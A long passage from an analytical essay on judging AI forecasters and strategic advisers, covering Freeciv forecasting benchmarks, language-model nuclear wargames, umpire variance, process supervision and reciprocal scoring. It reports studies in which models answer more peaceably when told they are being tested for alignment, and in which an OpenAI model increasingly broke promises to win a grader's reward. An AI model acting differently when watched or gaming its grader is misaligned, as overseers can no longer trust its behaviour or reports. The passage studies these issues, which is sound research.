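The models were scored on five percentiles that they gave for each amount. The outcome should fall below the 90th percentile 90% of the time, so the penalty is 0.1 times the gap if the outcome is below it and 0.9 times the gap if the outcome is above it. More capable models were better at recognising exponential growth, so they raised their 90th percentiles to allow for continued growth. When growth stopped, the outcome was so far below those percentiles that even 0.1 times the gap was a large penalty.

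In an invented example, an outbreak has reached 100 cases a week and has been doubling every week. Two forecasters predict weekly cases ten weeks ahead. One sets the 90th percentile at 2,000 cases and the other at 100,000. The outbreak fades, and only 500 people are ill. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.1 × (2,000 − 500) = 150, and the second's is 0.1 × (100,000 − 500) = 9,950.

Now suppose someone had asked both whether there would be more than 1,000 cases, and both had said 15%. Each gets a Brier score of 0.0225. The scores don't reflect the difference between their forecasts, because a yes-or-no question treats 2,000 cases and 100,000 cases the same when both are above the threshold. When Merrill and colleagues converted the Freeciv percentiles into yes-or-no forecasts, the correlation on the quantities that can collapse changed from −0.51 to +0.50. Most tests that compare AI systems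 with superforecasters use yes-or-no questions.

Most of the models' upper estimates were too low, so the more capable models were not simply overconfident about growth. In the measles data, only 21% of outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile at 16 weeks, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to the correct figure, but they did worse on average because a few very large overshoots outweighed many modest improvements. Whether this makes them worse advisers depends on the decision. A hospital ordering beds would suffer from an estimate fifty times too high, while an official who only needs to know whether to raise an alarm might prefer the more capable model.

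These results may also not generalise widely. Merrill and colleagues chose the housing, inflation and Covid-19 data because growth was known to have broken, so those results cannot show how often the problem arises. The measles data are better in this respect because they include every season with adequate records. The models also saw only unlabelled numbers. Telling them the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. For Covid-19, the more capable models did better again when given the country and starting date, though they may have remembered what happened.

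Labels did not help with hyperinflation, even though the four models the team questioned could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them. It still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. An adviser who can describe how crises end might also fail to use that knowledge when judging a crisis that is still escalating.

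### Why the two Freeciv results disagree

The November paper does not find this reversal in Freeciv. More capable models did better on its questions about amounts, with a correlation of 0.59, and they were ahead at every horizon. Much the same team used the same game, so the difference in results probably comes from the study design.

| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at each horizon | About 330 | 60 |
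| Outcomes for each question | 1 | 1,000 |
| Furthest forecast | 210 turns ahead | 150 turns ahead |
| Share of questions about quantities that often collapse | Two-thirds | 15% |
| Capability index of the models | 114 to 155 | 131 to 162 |

The most likely cause is the choice of questions. In May the reversal appeared only for treasuries, territory, population and city counts. The November set has no questions about treasuries, where the reversal had been strongest, and 45 about the other three. Most of the remaining 255 questions are about running totals, such as cities captured or wonders built, which can only rise. Lee and colleagues also left out civilisations that were wiped out in any replay, which removed the most extreme collapses.

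The shorter horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because the May correlation was already −0.36 at 150 turns. Luck may have contributed, since each May question had only one outcome and a few large crashes could have shifted the ranking, whereas 1,000 replays average out such accidents. The newest models may also have become better at handling growth that breaks down. Running the November models on the May questions would separate these explanations, but neither paper reports such a test.

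The two papers agree more than their headlines suggest. In November, too, the models' upper estimates in Freeciv were mostly too low. At 150 turns, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, rather than the expected 25%. The more capable models forecast better than the others, but still not well, since none of the 24 came near the simple rule's accuracy on amounts.

### From forecasting to advice

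Forecasting what computer players will do differs from advising one of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, a benchmark of 475 worlds in a modified version of Freeciv. It covers three abilities: forecasting, inferring hidden facts such as how aggressive a civilisation is, and predicting what a change to the world will do. To test the third, they saved a game and continued it with a real change, with no change, and with a placebo, a change too small or irrelevant to matter.

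Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. On the measure used, an exact prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0. If a gift of gold raises a civilisation's score by 10 points and a model predicts 25, the result is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate. They also shifted their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. In ForecastBench-Sim, when facts were revealed, the models also usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

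Li and colleagues then had four models advise another AI system that was playing the game. In 36 worlds, they compared plans made with advice to plans the player had revised alone, running each plan four times for 20 turns. The first three columns of scores show each adviser's progress from a simple baseline towards an estimated maximum. The last column shows the change in the player's game score.

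| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.66 |

Of the four advisers, the best forecaster gave the worst advice. The ranking by usefulness exactly matches the ranking by skill at inferring hidden facts. With four advisers and three abilities, at least one such match would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this is only a hint. It is still valuable because few studies measure forecasting and advice in the same models. In one game, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one and told it to spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. GPT-5.6 Sol once recommended a tax rise to pay for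 defences against an attack that never came.

Some researchers use simulators to train models to predict the results of longer plans. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained in three text-based environments, including one called CEO-Bench. The model reads a sequence of actions and lists what each one changes, so the trainers can score the intermediate steps as well as the final result. When predicting ten actions ahead on CEO-Bench, it did 9.3% better than the strongest method that worked directly from the raw history. The team tested the model on new runs of the environments it had trained in, so the result shows that training in a simulator improves prediction in that simulator.

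### Whether the skill belongs to the simulator

A model may do well in a simulated world because it knows how the program works. The clearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of Freeciv's rules and regularities that drew on 447 other worlds. Its overall score rose from 28 to 51 out of 100, and its score for predicting effects from −0.60 to +0.13. A large part of what the benchmark measures is therefore knowledge of Freeciv. The textbook equations did well in the epidemic test for a similar reason, since the simulated disease follows nearly the same equations, whereas people in a real epidemic also change their behaviour when they see others fall ill.

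A model trained in a simulator can also learn things that are false elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that in Freeciv's standard program, wars rarely ended once begun, and several personality traits had little or no effect on how a civilisation behaved. They rewrote parts of the program to allow ceasefires and make the traits affect behaviour. A model trained on the standard game could have learned that peace talks are useless. The computer players also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

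Some of the same mistakes, however, appear in real data. Lee and colleagues found that measles cases exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 82% of the time at 20 weeks, the same kind of error as in Freeciv. The check was not entirely new, because the May paper had already reported that the upper estimates for the same measles seasons were too low. Still, it shows that a simulator can reveal a weakness that matters outside it. But a shared weakness is not evidence that the adviser who does better in the game will also do better in reality, which an evaluator choosing between advisers needs to know.

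Comparisons with real-world leaderboards test that more directly. The November scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which scores forecasts on live market questions. The correlation with ForecastBench was only 0.37, but ForecastBench had no scores for six of the eight most capable models, and narrowing the range of ability in this way tends to lower a correlation.

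The high correlations may mostly reflect general ability. The November scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability index, and a more capable model would tend to do well on every leaderboard. After adjusting for that index, the correlations with the three leaderboards were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was distinguishable from zero. Models may have a specific forecasting skill that applies both in simulators and to the news, but there are too few data to establish this.

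CivWorldBench has a similar difficulty. Its scores correlated with real-world leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a general capability index. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it measures forecasting in particular. But each comparison used only four to six models, and even with six, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from just below zero to 0.98.

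All these leaderboards score quick tasks, so the correlations at best link simulated worlds to quick tasks, not to strategic decisions. Lee and colleagues suggest using replays to train forecasters, since new worlds could supply any number of rare events and conditional questions. They have not yet tested whether a model trained this way forecasts real events better.

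## Wargames and crisis simulations played by language models

Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, but in a wargame people or language models control the opposing sides. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model of warfare without real forces, in which the players' decisions affect events and those events affect their next decisions.

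In a wargame, the players make choices, and a rulebook or an umpire determines whether an attack succeeds or a threat works. Language models can play many games for little money, producing thousands of decisions. The results are not independent evidence about which decisions were right, because every consequence comes from the rules or the umpire. An adviser who misjudges the enemy can win a wargame if the umpire shares the misjudgment, whereas in a real crisis the adviser might eventually discover the mistake.

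### The umpire problem

In the 1820s, players of the Prussian game *Kriegsspiel* settled battles with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires used their own judgment instead because the rules were too slow, as Epstein (2026) recounts in *Thumb on the scale*. Both methods are still in use, and Epstein tested how much the choice between them matters when the umpire is a language model. The test used 378 actions from nine games about a security breach by AI agents. The players' moves were scripted and the die rolls stayed fixed, so any difference in results came from the umpire.

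In one case, a player claimed that an action had a 60% chance of working, and the 20-sided die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the claim set a target of 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. A language model that was free to judge for itself set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed on the same roll.

When the same AI umpire judged all the actions a second time, it changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes if it had to start from the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% if it judged freely. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Most of these reversals cancelled out, and the number of successful actions rose by only eight, so the overall success rate alone would show little of the change.

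The rulebook always gives the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. In Epstein's game, the target depends on the odds that players claim for themselves. Claiming 90% instead of 60% in the example above would lower the target from 9 to 3 and raise the chance of success from 70% to 95%. A model trained to win this game would probably learn to exaggerate its odds. Epstein measured how much the rulings varied but did not try to establish which were correct.

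In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that umpires are the dominant players in a wargame, although designers treat them as impartial. He thinks the usual methods fail on novel problems with little experience or data to draw on, such as a regional nuclear conflict. Those are also the problems for which governments most need a substitute for real outcomes.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

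*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) is the best-known recent study. In each game, language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of the three models met six times, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended move and privately chose its actual move. It chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program then revealed both moves at once. The side that moved higher up the ladder usually gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them further up the ladder.

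The two win columns exclude games that models played against themselves, but the other figures include them. The forecasting error is the average distance between the predicted and actual moves on a scale from −95 to 1,000.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Forecasting error | Games in which it reached a limited nuclear strike or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 86% |
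| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 79% |

At least one side reached that level in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a slightly lower level the other two times. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the opponent back down. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

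Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to concede, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is that refusing to concede was good play. Under the rules, a player who conceded would usually end up below the opponent on the ladder and lose territory. The briefings added to the incentive. According to one, backing down would cause allies to defect, and according to another, the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate.

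The scoring also affects which model looks wise. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as "pathologically passive" in games without a deadline, and it lost all four such games against other models. But many governments would be happy with the result when it played itself. The game ran the full 40 turns with no nuclear strike, and one side ended about half a point behind.

GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. It won none of its 4 games without a deadline and 6 of its 8 games with one, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference to winning. The sharp change in the model's choices makes luck a less likely explanation. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

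The models' predictions of each other's moves are the study's closest equivalent to a quick task with a resolved outcome. The best forecaster won the most games overall and the worst won the fewest, but with three models that ordering would arise by chance one time in six. The more useful evidence is that Gemini had a good record of predicting an opponent's ordinary moves but missed the most important one. In that game GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional weapons on the next. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes, because the deadline was close and it was losing.

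### From the 2024 studies to larger tests

Concern about language models in wargames grew after two studies in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulations in which eight countries chose among 27 actions over 14 days. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' behavior.

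Those models are now obsolete, and later work has tested newer ones on many more questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, at up to 22%.

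This result looks very different from Payne's, partly because it counts choices rather than games. A typical game in Payne's study involved about 31 choices. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include one. Payne's figure also covers some threats, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike on his ladder. The two studies also used mostly different models, and Jensen and colleagues did not award territory for escalating. Neither figure reliably estimates how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

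The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone who asked only once could easily have misjudged what a model tends to recommend.

A model's behaviour in one area of nuclear policy was a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. The fixed list of answers explains some of the refusals, since a test that offers only yes or no gives an adviser no credit for thinking of a better option. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few arms control questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and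 each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### How much the set-up changes the answer

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a version of Rivera's game with a small model from Mistral. They scored each country's actions from −2 for a peace initiative to 60 for a nuclear strike. The average score was 6.37 with the original settings. Making the model's output less random reduced the average to 3.33. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the average to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes.

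Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature because users can easily control escalation. But the same results show that the advice depends heavily on a few words in the instructions. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a country that disarmed every day, whatever its neighbours did, would have had the best possible score.

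Models also answer differently when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war to change another government's policy. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7, and it fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

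All 20 models became less willing to fight, and they also weighed the facts differently. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 models without the added sentence. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 of them, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. An official who approved a model based on its answers with the added sentence might therefore get advice that reflects different priorities once the model was in use. The cue was unusually blunt, so the experiment does not show how much a model's answers would change if it merely suspected a test.

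The language of the question can also have a large effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. None of these studies can establish which version of the advice is best. Most people would prefer the less warlike answers, but a government can also lose a great deal by failing to respond to an attack, and the experiments did not measure those losses.

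### What agreement with people shows

Researchers often compare models with human players when they lack correct answers. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four simulations that American universities had run with groups of students. Three were about international tensions and one was about a wildfire. Six models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of three to six actions.

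The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Random choices from lists of three to six actions would match 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round agreement may have been little better than chance. Only one group of students seems to have played each country or organisation, so it is also unclear how much agreement to expect even between two groups of students.

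Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement between a model and a group of students does not measure the quality of a decision. Both may choose sanctions when sanctions are a mistake, and if they disagree, either could be right. Experienced officials would be a better comparison than students, but their choices would still be opinions about the best action, as are expert ratings of advice.

Models may be useful for the more modest aim of predicting how people will behave. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three earlier experiments on hawkish bias, the tendency of certain errors of judgment to favour aggressive policies. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, the second whether they are more likely to see an incident as deliberate when it has killed people, and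 the third whether they like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

The human data came from 771 groups. In some, the members were equals, while in others a leader heard advice and then decided. Zhu and colleagues built matching groups from copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each given the profile of a survey respondent. In five of six comparisons, the bias went in the same direction in the human and simulated groups. If each comparison were a coin toss, at least five would match 11% of the time. GPT-4o also came out two years after the human results, so its training data may include reports of them.

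The simulation was much worse at predicting which individuals a bias would affect most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 possible links between personal characteristics and the strength of a bias. They found six statistically significant links among the humans and eleven in the simulation, but no link appeared in both. They recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, which seems reasonable on this evidence.

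But even a perfect match would be a poor qualification for an adviser, because these experiments measure mistakes. A model that reproduced those mistakes would help a government anticipate how a foreign cabinet might misread an accident, but its advice to that government would contain the same misreading.

### Whether human wargames predict real behaviour

Matching human players is also worth less if those players don't behave in games as leaders do in crises. In the early 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed political and military games about the Cold War. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. At least one of these groups must have been a poor guide to how a real government would act in the same circumstances.

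RAND's staff argued for years about the value of crisis games. In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged a series of papers on the subject. Schelling defended the games, while Levine worried that readers would treat their results as evidence for a policy even when they were not. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that Levine thought the papers still relevant enough to republish in 1991.

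The defenders' best example is Sigma, a set of games about the war in Vietnam that the Pentagon ran in 1964, the same year as the exchange. According to Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, the North Vietnamese side countered every American move despite heavy losses, and the games predicted a political crisis in the United States and no plausible route to military victory. The war went much the same way. The article says these insights did not reach the administration, although McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, had taken part in games that year.

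Sigma shows that a wargame can reveal a danger that officials are neglecting. It is weak evidence that wargames are generally accurate, because people remember it for having been right. A fair assessment would need a list of games drawn up before anyone knew how events turned out, with a record of what each game had predicted. It would also have to account for games that changed policy, because if a game persuades a government to avoid a disastrous war, its forecast is never tested.

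Rubel regards wargaming as a method of research, and Sigma was useful in that way. The games suggested how the enemy might respond to bombing, and officials could then have checked that possibility against other evidence. Rewarding an adviser based on the result of a game skips that check.

### A model trained to win

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a crisis adviser by having it play a wargame thousands of times. On the first turn, the model either escalates or waits and offers a trade. Under a rule like Payne's, the side that escalates further gains territory. Early escalation wins 70% of the games and waiting wins 30%. In the real crises the game is meant to represent, early escalation would achieve the government's aims 40% of the time and waiting 60%.

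The model earns a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. As in outcome-based training on news events, the algorithm encourages whatever does better than average. If the model escalates early in a share *x* of its games, its average reward is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

Escalating therefore beats the average by 0.7 − (0.3 + 0.4x), or 0.4(1 − x). That is positive until the model escalates every time.

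| Share of games with early escalation | Average reward | Escalating, compared with average | Waiting, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 0.66 | +0.04 | −0.36 |

A model that began by choosing at random would win half its games. After training, it would win 70%, and it would do just as well in new games the developer had held out for validation. But its success rate in real crises would have fallen from 50% to 40%.

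Playing more games does not correct the umpire's error. After 100 games with early escalation, the developer knows the win rate to within about nine percentage points, and after 10,000 to within about one. But the estimate converges on the umpire's figure of 70%, which is 30 points away from the real one. The adviser described earlier who always recommended blockades could have discovered the mistake by trying a strike. This model has already tried both options thousands of times, and if a game were replayed from a saved position, the same umpire would decide the result.

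Adding a second umpire might not correct the error either. Suppose the second umpire judged half the games by a rulebook that happened to match reality exactly, and the model could not tell which rulebook applied. Early escalation would then win 55% of all games and waiting 45%, so the model would still learn to escalate. Testing the model under each rulebook separately would at least show that the better opening depends on the rulebook. The developer would still need evidence about how escalation affects real crises to know which rulebook to keep.

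## Judging the reasoning when the outcome is missing

*Process-based judgment* means scoring how an adviser reached a decision instead of how the decision turned out. Unlike a wargame, it doesn't need an umpire to guess what each action would lead to. For example, an official reading a memo that recommends a blockade can check whether it also considers a strike, whether its facts are right and whether its conclusion follows from them. The graders can be people or other AI models, and they often use a rubric, which lists the points to look for and the marks for each.

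The best-known argument for training AI systems this way is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought. They want developers to break a task into steps that people can understand and to supervise each step. One reason is that outcomes are unavailable for long-range forecasting and policy decisions. Another is that a system rewarded for results may find ways to score well without achieving the aim.

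*The spectrum*, the main part of Stuhlmüller and Byun's 2022 essay for Ought, compares two ways to train a business adviser. Developers could reward it for the eventual returns on its product launches and hiring decisions, or train it to imitate choices that a human supervisor approves in advance after a thorough review using AI tools. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. This example applies less well to a plan for ending a crisis, which has few parts that anyone can test separately in the way that engineers test a telescope's parts on the ground.

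### Where grading the steps works

Grading the steps has worked well in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared rewarding a model for correct final answers with rewarding it for each correct step. Rewarding the steps produced significantly better results, even when measured by final answers alone. But nobody can check a step such as "Khrushchev will back down if he can save face" the way a mathematician can check whether a mathematical step is valid.

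When outcomes are available, evaluators may not need to grade the steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from graded steps if the training data cover enough of the possible situations. The extra data needed grow only moderately with the number of steps. Grading the steps is therefore most attractive when outcomes are missing, but then evaluators can't use outcomes to check the graders.

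Judging the reasoning can catch faults that a good result would hide. Gritta, Paul and colleagues argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that scoring AI agents only on results can obscure risky behaviour, such as skipping critical steps or relying on outdated knowledge. One model earned an excellent Brier score for its forecast of a meeting between Trump and Iran. Its reasoning treated the 2024 election as undecided, and anyone who read it would have failed the forecast.

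### Advice that pleases the rater

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* describes training a system on human approval. People occasionally audit a random piece of the system's output, and how much they like it compared with the alternatives becomes the training signal. Unlike raters of arithmetic, who have seen thousands of right and wrong answers, raters of strategic advice have had as little feedback as the advisers, so they may approve of analysis that merely looks sound.

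A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a rater's score for a memo is the sum of its soundness and its appeal, where appeal covers everything else that impresses the rater, such as confident prose. The two are independent, and appeal has a standard deviation of 2 while soundness has one of 1. Measuring everything from the average memo,

expected soundness = score / (1² + 2²) = score / 5

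The best-rated of 100 memos will score about 5.6 on average, with about 1.1 coming from soundness and 4.5 from appeal. The rater still gets a better memo than a random choice, but greatly overrates it. The result can be worse if sound memos tend to be less appealing, perhaps because they admit more doubt. If the correlation between soundness and appeal is below −0.5, higher-rated memos are on average less sound than lower-rated ones.

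Some evidence suggests that language models' strategic advice follows fashion. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to language models. The models mostly favored standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, helping workers over automating their jobs, and long-term over short-term strategies, even when the details of the company changed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the study covered seven models and 15,000 simulations. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often didn't change the preference.

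The models' agreement suggests that they made little use of the facts of each case. It does not prove that they were wrong, because the dilemmas had no known correct answers and a long-term strategy may well suit most firms. The researchers trace the preferences to the models' training text, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated, so the study is not evidence that rater approval causes trendslop. But raters who have read the same business articles are unlikely to correct it, and each memo can seem tailored to its firm when read alone. An evaluator could detect the problem without knowing any outcome by changing a decisive fact and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

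Training can also make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves like one that pursues its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these models apart. They trained two copies of the same OpenAI model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the work.

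| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. These versions had received no safety training, the grader was an automated program, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that some other feature of the documents pushed the models towards one side. The experiment gives developers a reason to worry about rewarding approval, although it did not involve strategic advice or human raters.

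A model that pursues the grader's reward does less harm when the grader applies a proper scoring rule to a known outcome, because honest probabilities then earn the most on average. Chandak and colleagues even explain the scoring rule to the model in one of their test prompts. If a panel of foreign policy experts did the grading instead, a model could earn reward by writing what the panel likes to read, even if it was inaccurate.

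### Checking that probabilities fit together

An evaluator can find some errors without relying on anyone's taste. Suppose an adviser puts the chance that an opponent will retaliate against a blockade at 30%. The adviser puts the chance of war at 50% if the opponent retaliates, 5% if it does not, and 10% overall. The first three figures imply an overall chance of

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%

which contradicts the adviser's 10%. One way to measure the contradiction is to ask how much a bettor could win for certain by trading at the adviser's own odds. The bettor makes three trades:

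- The bettor pays $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is war.
- The bettor sells the adviser a bet on war whose price depends on the opponent. The adviser pays $50 if the opponent retaliates or $5 if it does not, and receives $100 if there is war.
- The bettor sells the adviser, for $13.50, a ticket that pays $45 if the opponent retaliates.

| What happens | War ticket | Conditional bet | Retaliation ticket | Bettor's profit |
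|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation and war | +$90.00 | −$50.00 | −$31.50 | $8.50 |
| Retaliation, no war | −$10.00 | +$50.00 | −$31.50 | $8.50 |
| War without retaliation | +$90.00 | −$95.00 | +$13.50 | $8.50 |
| Neither | −$10.00 | +$5.00 | +$13.50 | $8.50 |

The bettor wins $8.50 whatever happens, which matches the gap of 8.5 points between 18.5% and 10%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applied a measure of this kind and a statistical one to a range of AI forecasters. Some of the checks correlated strongly with the forecasters' Brier scores.

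But the adviser could remove the contradiction either by raising the overall chance of war to 18.5% or by cutting the chance of war after retaliation from 50% to about 22%. The check doesn't show which correction is better, although a government would want to know whether retaliation means an even chance of war. Rewarding consistency could also make it a weaker sign of accuracy, because a model can learn to make its numbers agree without learning anything about the opponent.

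Consistency checks apply even to options that nobody tries, so an evaluator can examine the probabilities for a strike as easily as those for a blockade. However, two advisers could pass every check and still give opposite advice. One might put the risk of war at 18.5% after a blockade and 40% after a strike, while the other reverses the figures.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* uses the judgment of skilled forecasters in place of the missing outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks both the same question. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same and report the result.

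*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people forecast as well when they are scored against other forecasters' predictions as when they are scored on outcomes. It used ten questions with answers due within a month, including Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group of online participants was told that the actual outcomes would determine their scores, a second that they would earn more by matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third that they would not be scored. The analysis covered 1,284 people. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel and −0.34 for those without a score. The first two groups did not differ significantly, and both clearly beat the third. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, people scored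 on outcomes did slightly better.

Accountability improved the forecasts, whether people answered for the outcome or for their agreement with a skilled panel. The experiment did not include people who had to answer for the quality of their reasoning. *Process Orientation*, an essay on work, recommends judging people on their reasoning, by asking whether each decision was right given what they knew at the time. The results from Karger and colleagues do not show whether this would produce better or worse forecasts than scoring by outcomes.

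The panel members in this experiment also expected to be scored on actual outcomes, which tied their answers to reality. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that participants may have thought the superforecasters' answers were much closer to the truth than their own. If so, they had a stronger reason to look for the truth than they would when predicting the answers of people no better informed than themselves.

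In their second study, Karger and colleagues applied the method to policies. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 if nothing changed, and how many under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The forecasters had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same, which made the questions causal. The organisers could score the answers whether or not the government acted.

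The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest benefit, more than 40,000 deaths prevented in 2020, from a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Nobody can check that estimate, but the forecasts without a new policy could be checked. They were too low, an error that reciprocal scoring cannot penalise if both teams share it. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

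A team can get the total wrong and still compare the policies correctly. Later research found, as the teams had, that banning large gatherings had little effect. But it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated the best single policy. The orders that governments issued, however, were often less strict than the one in the question.

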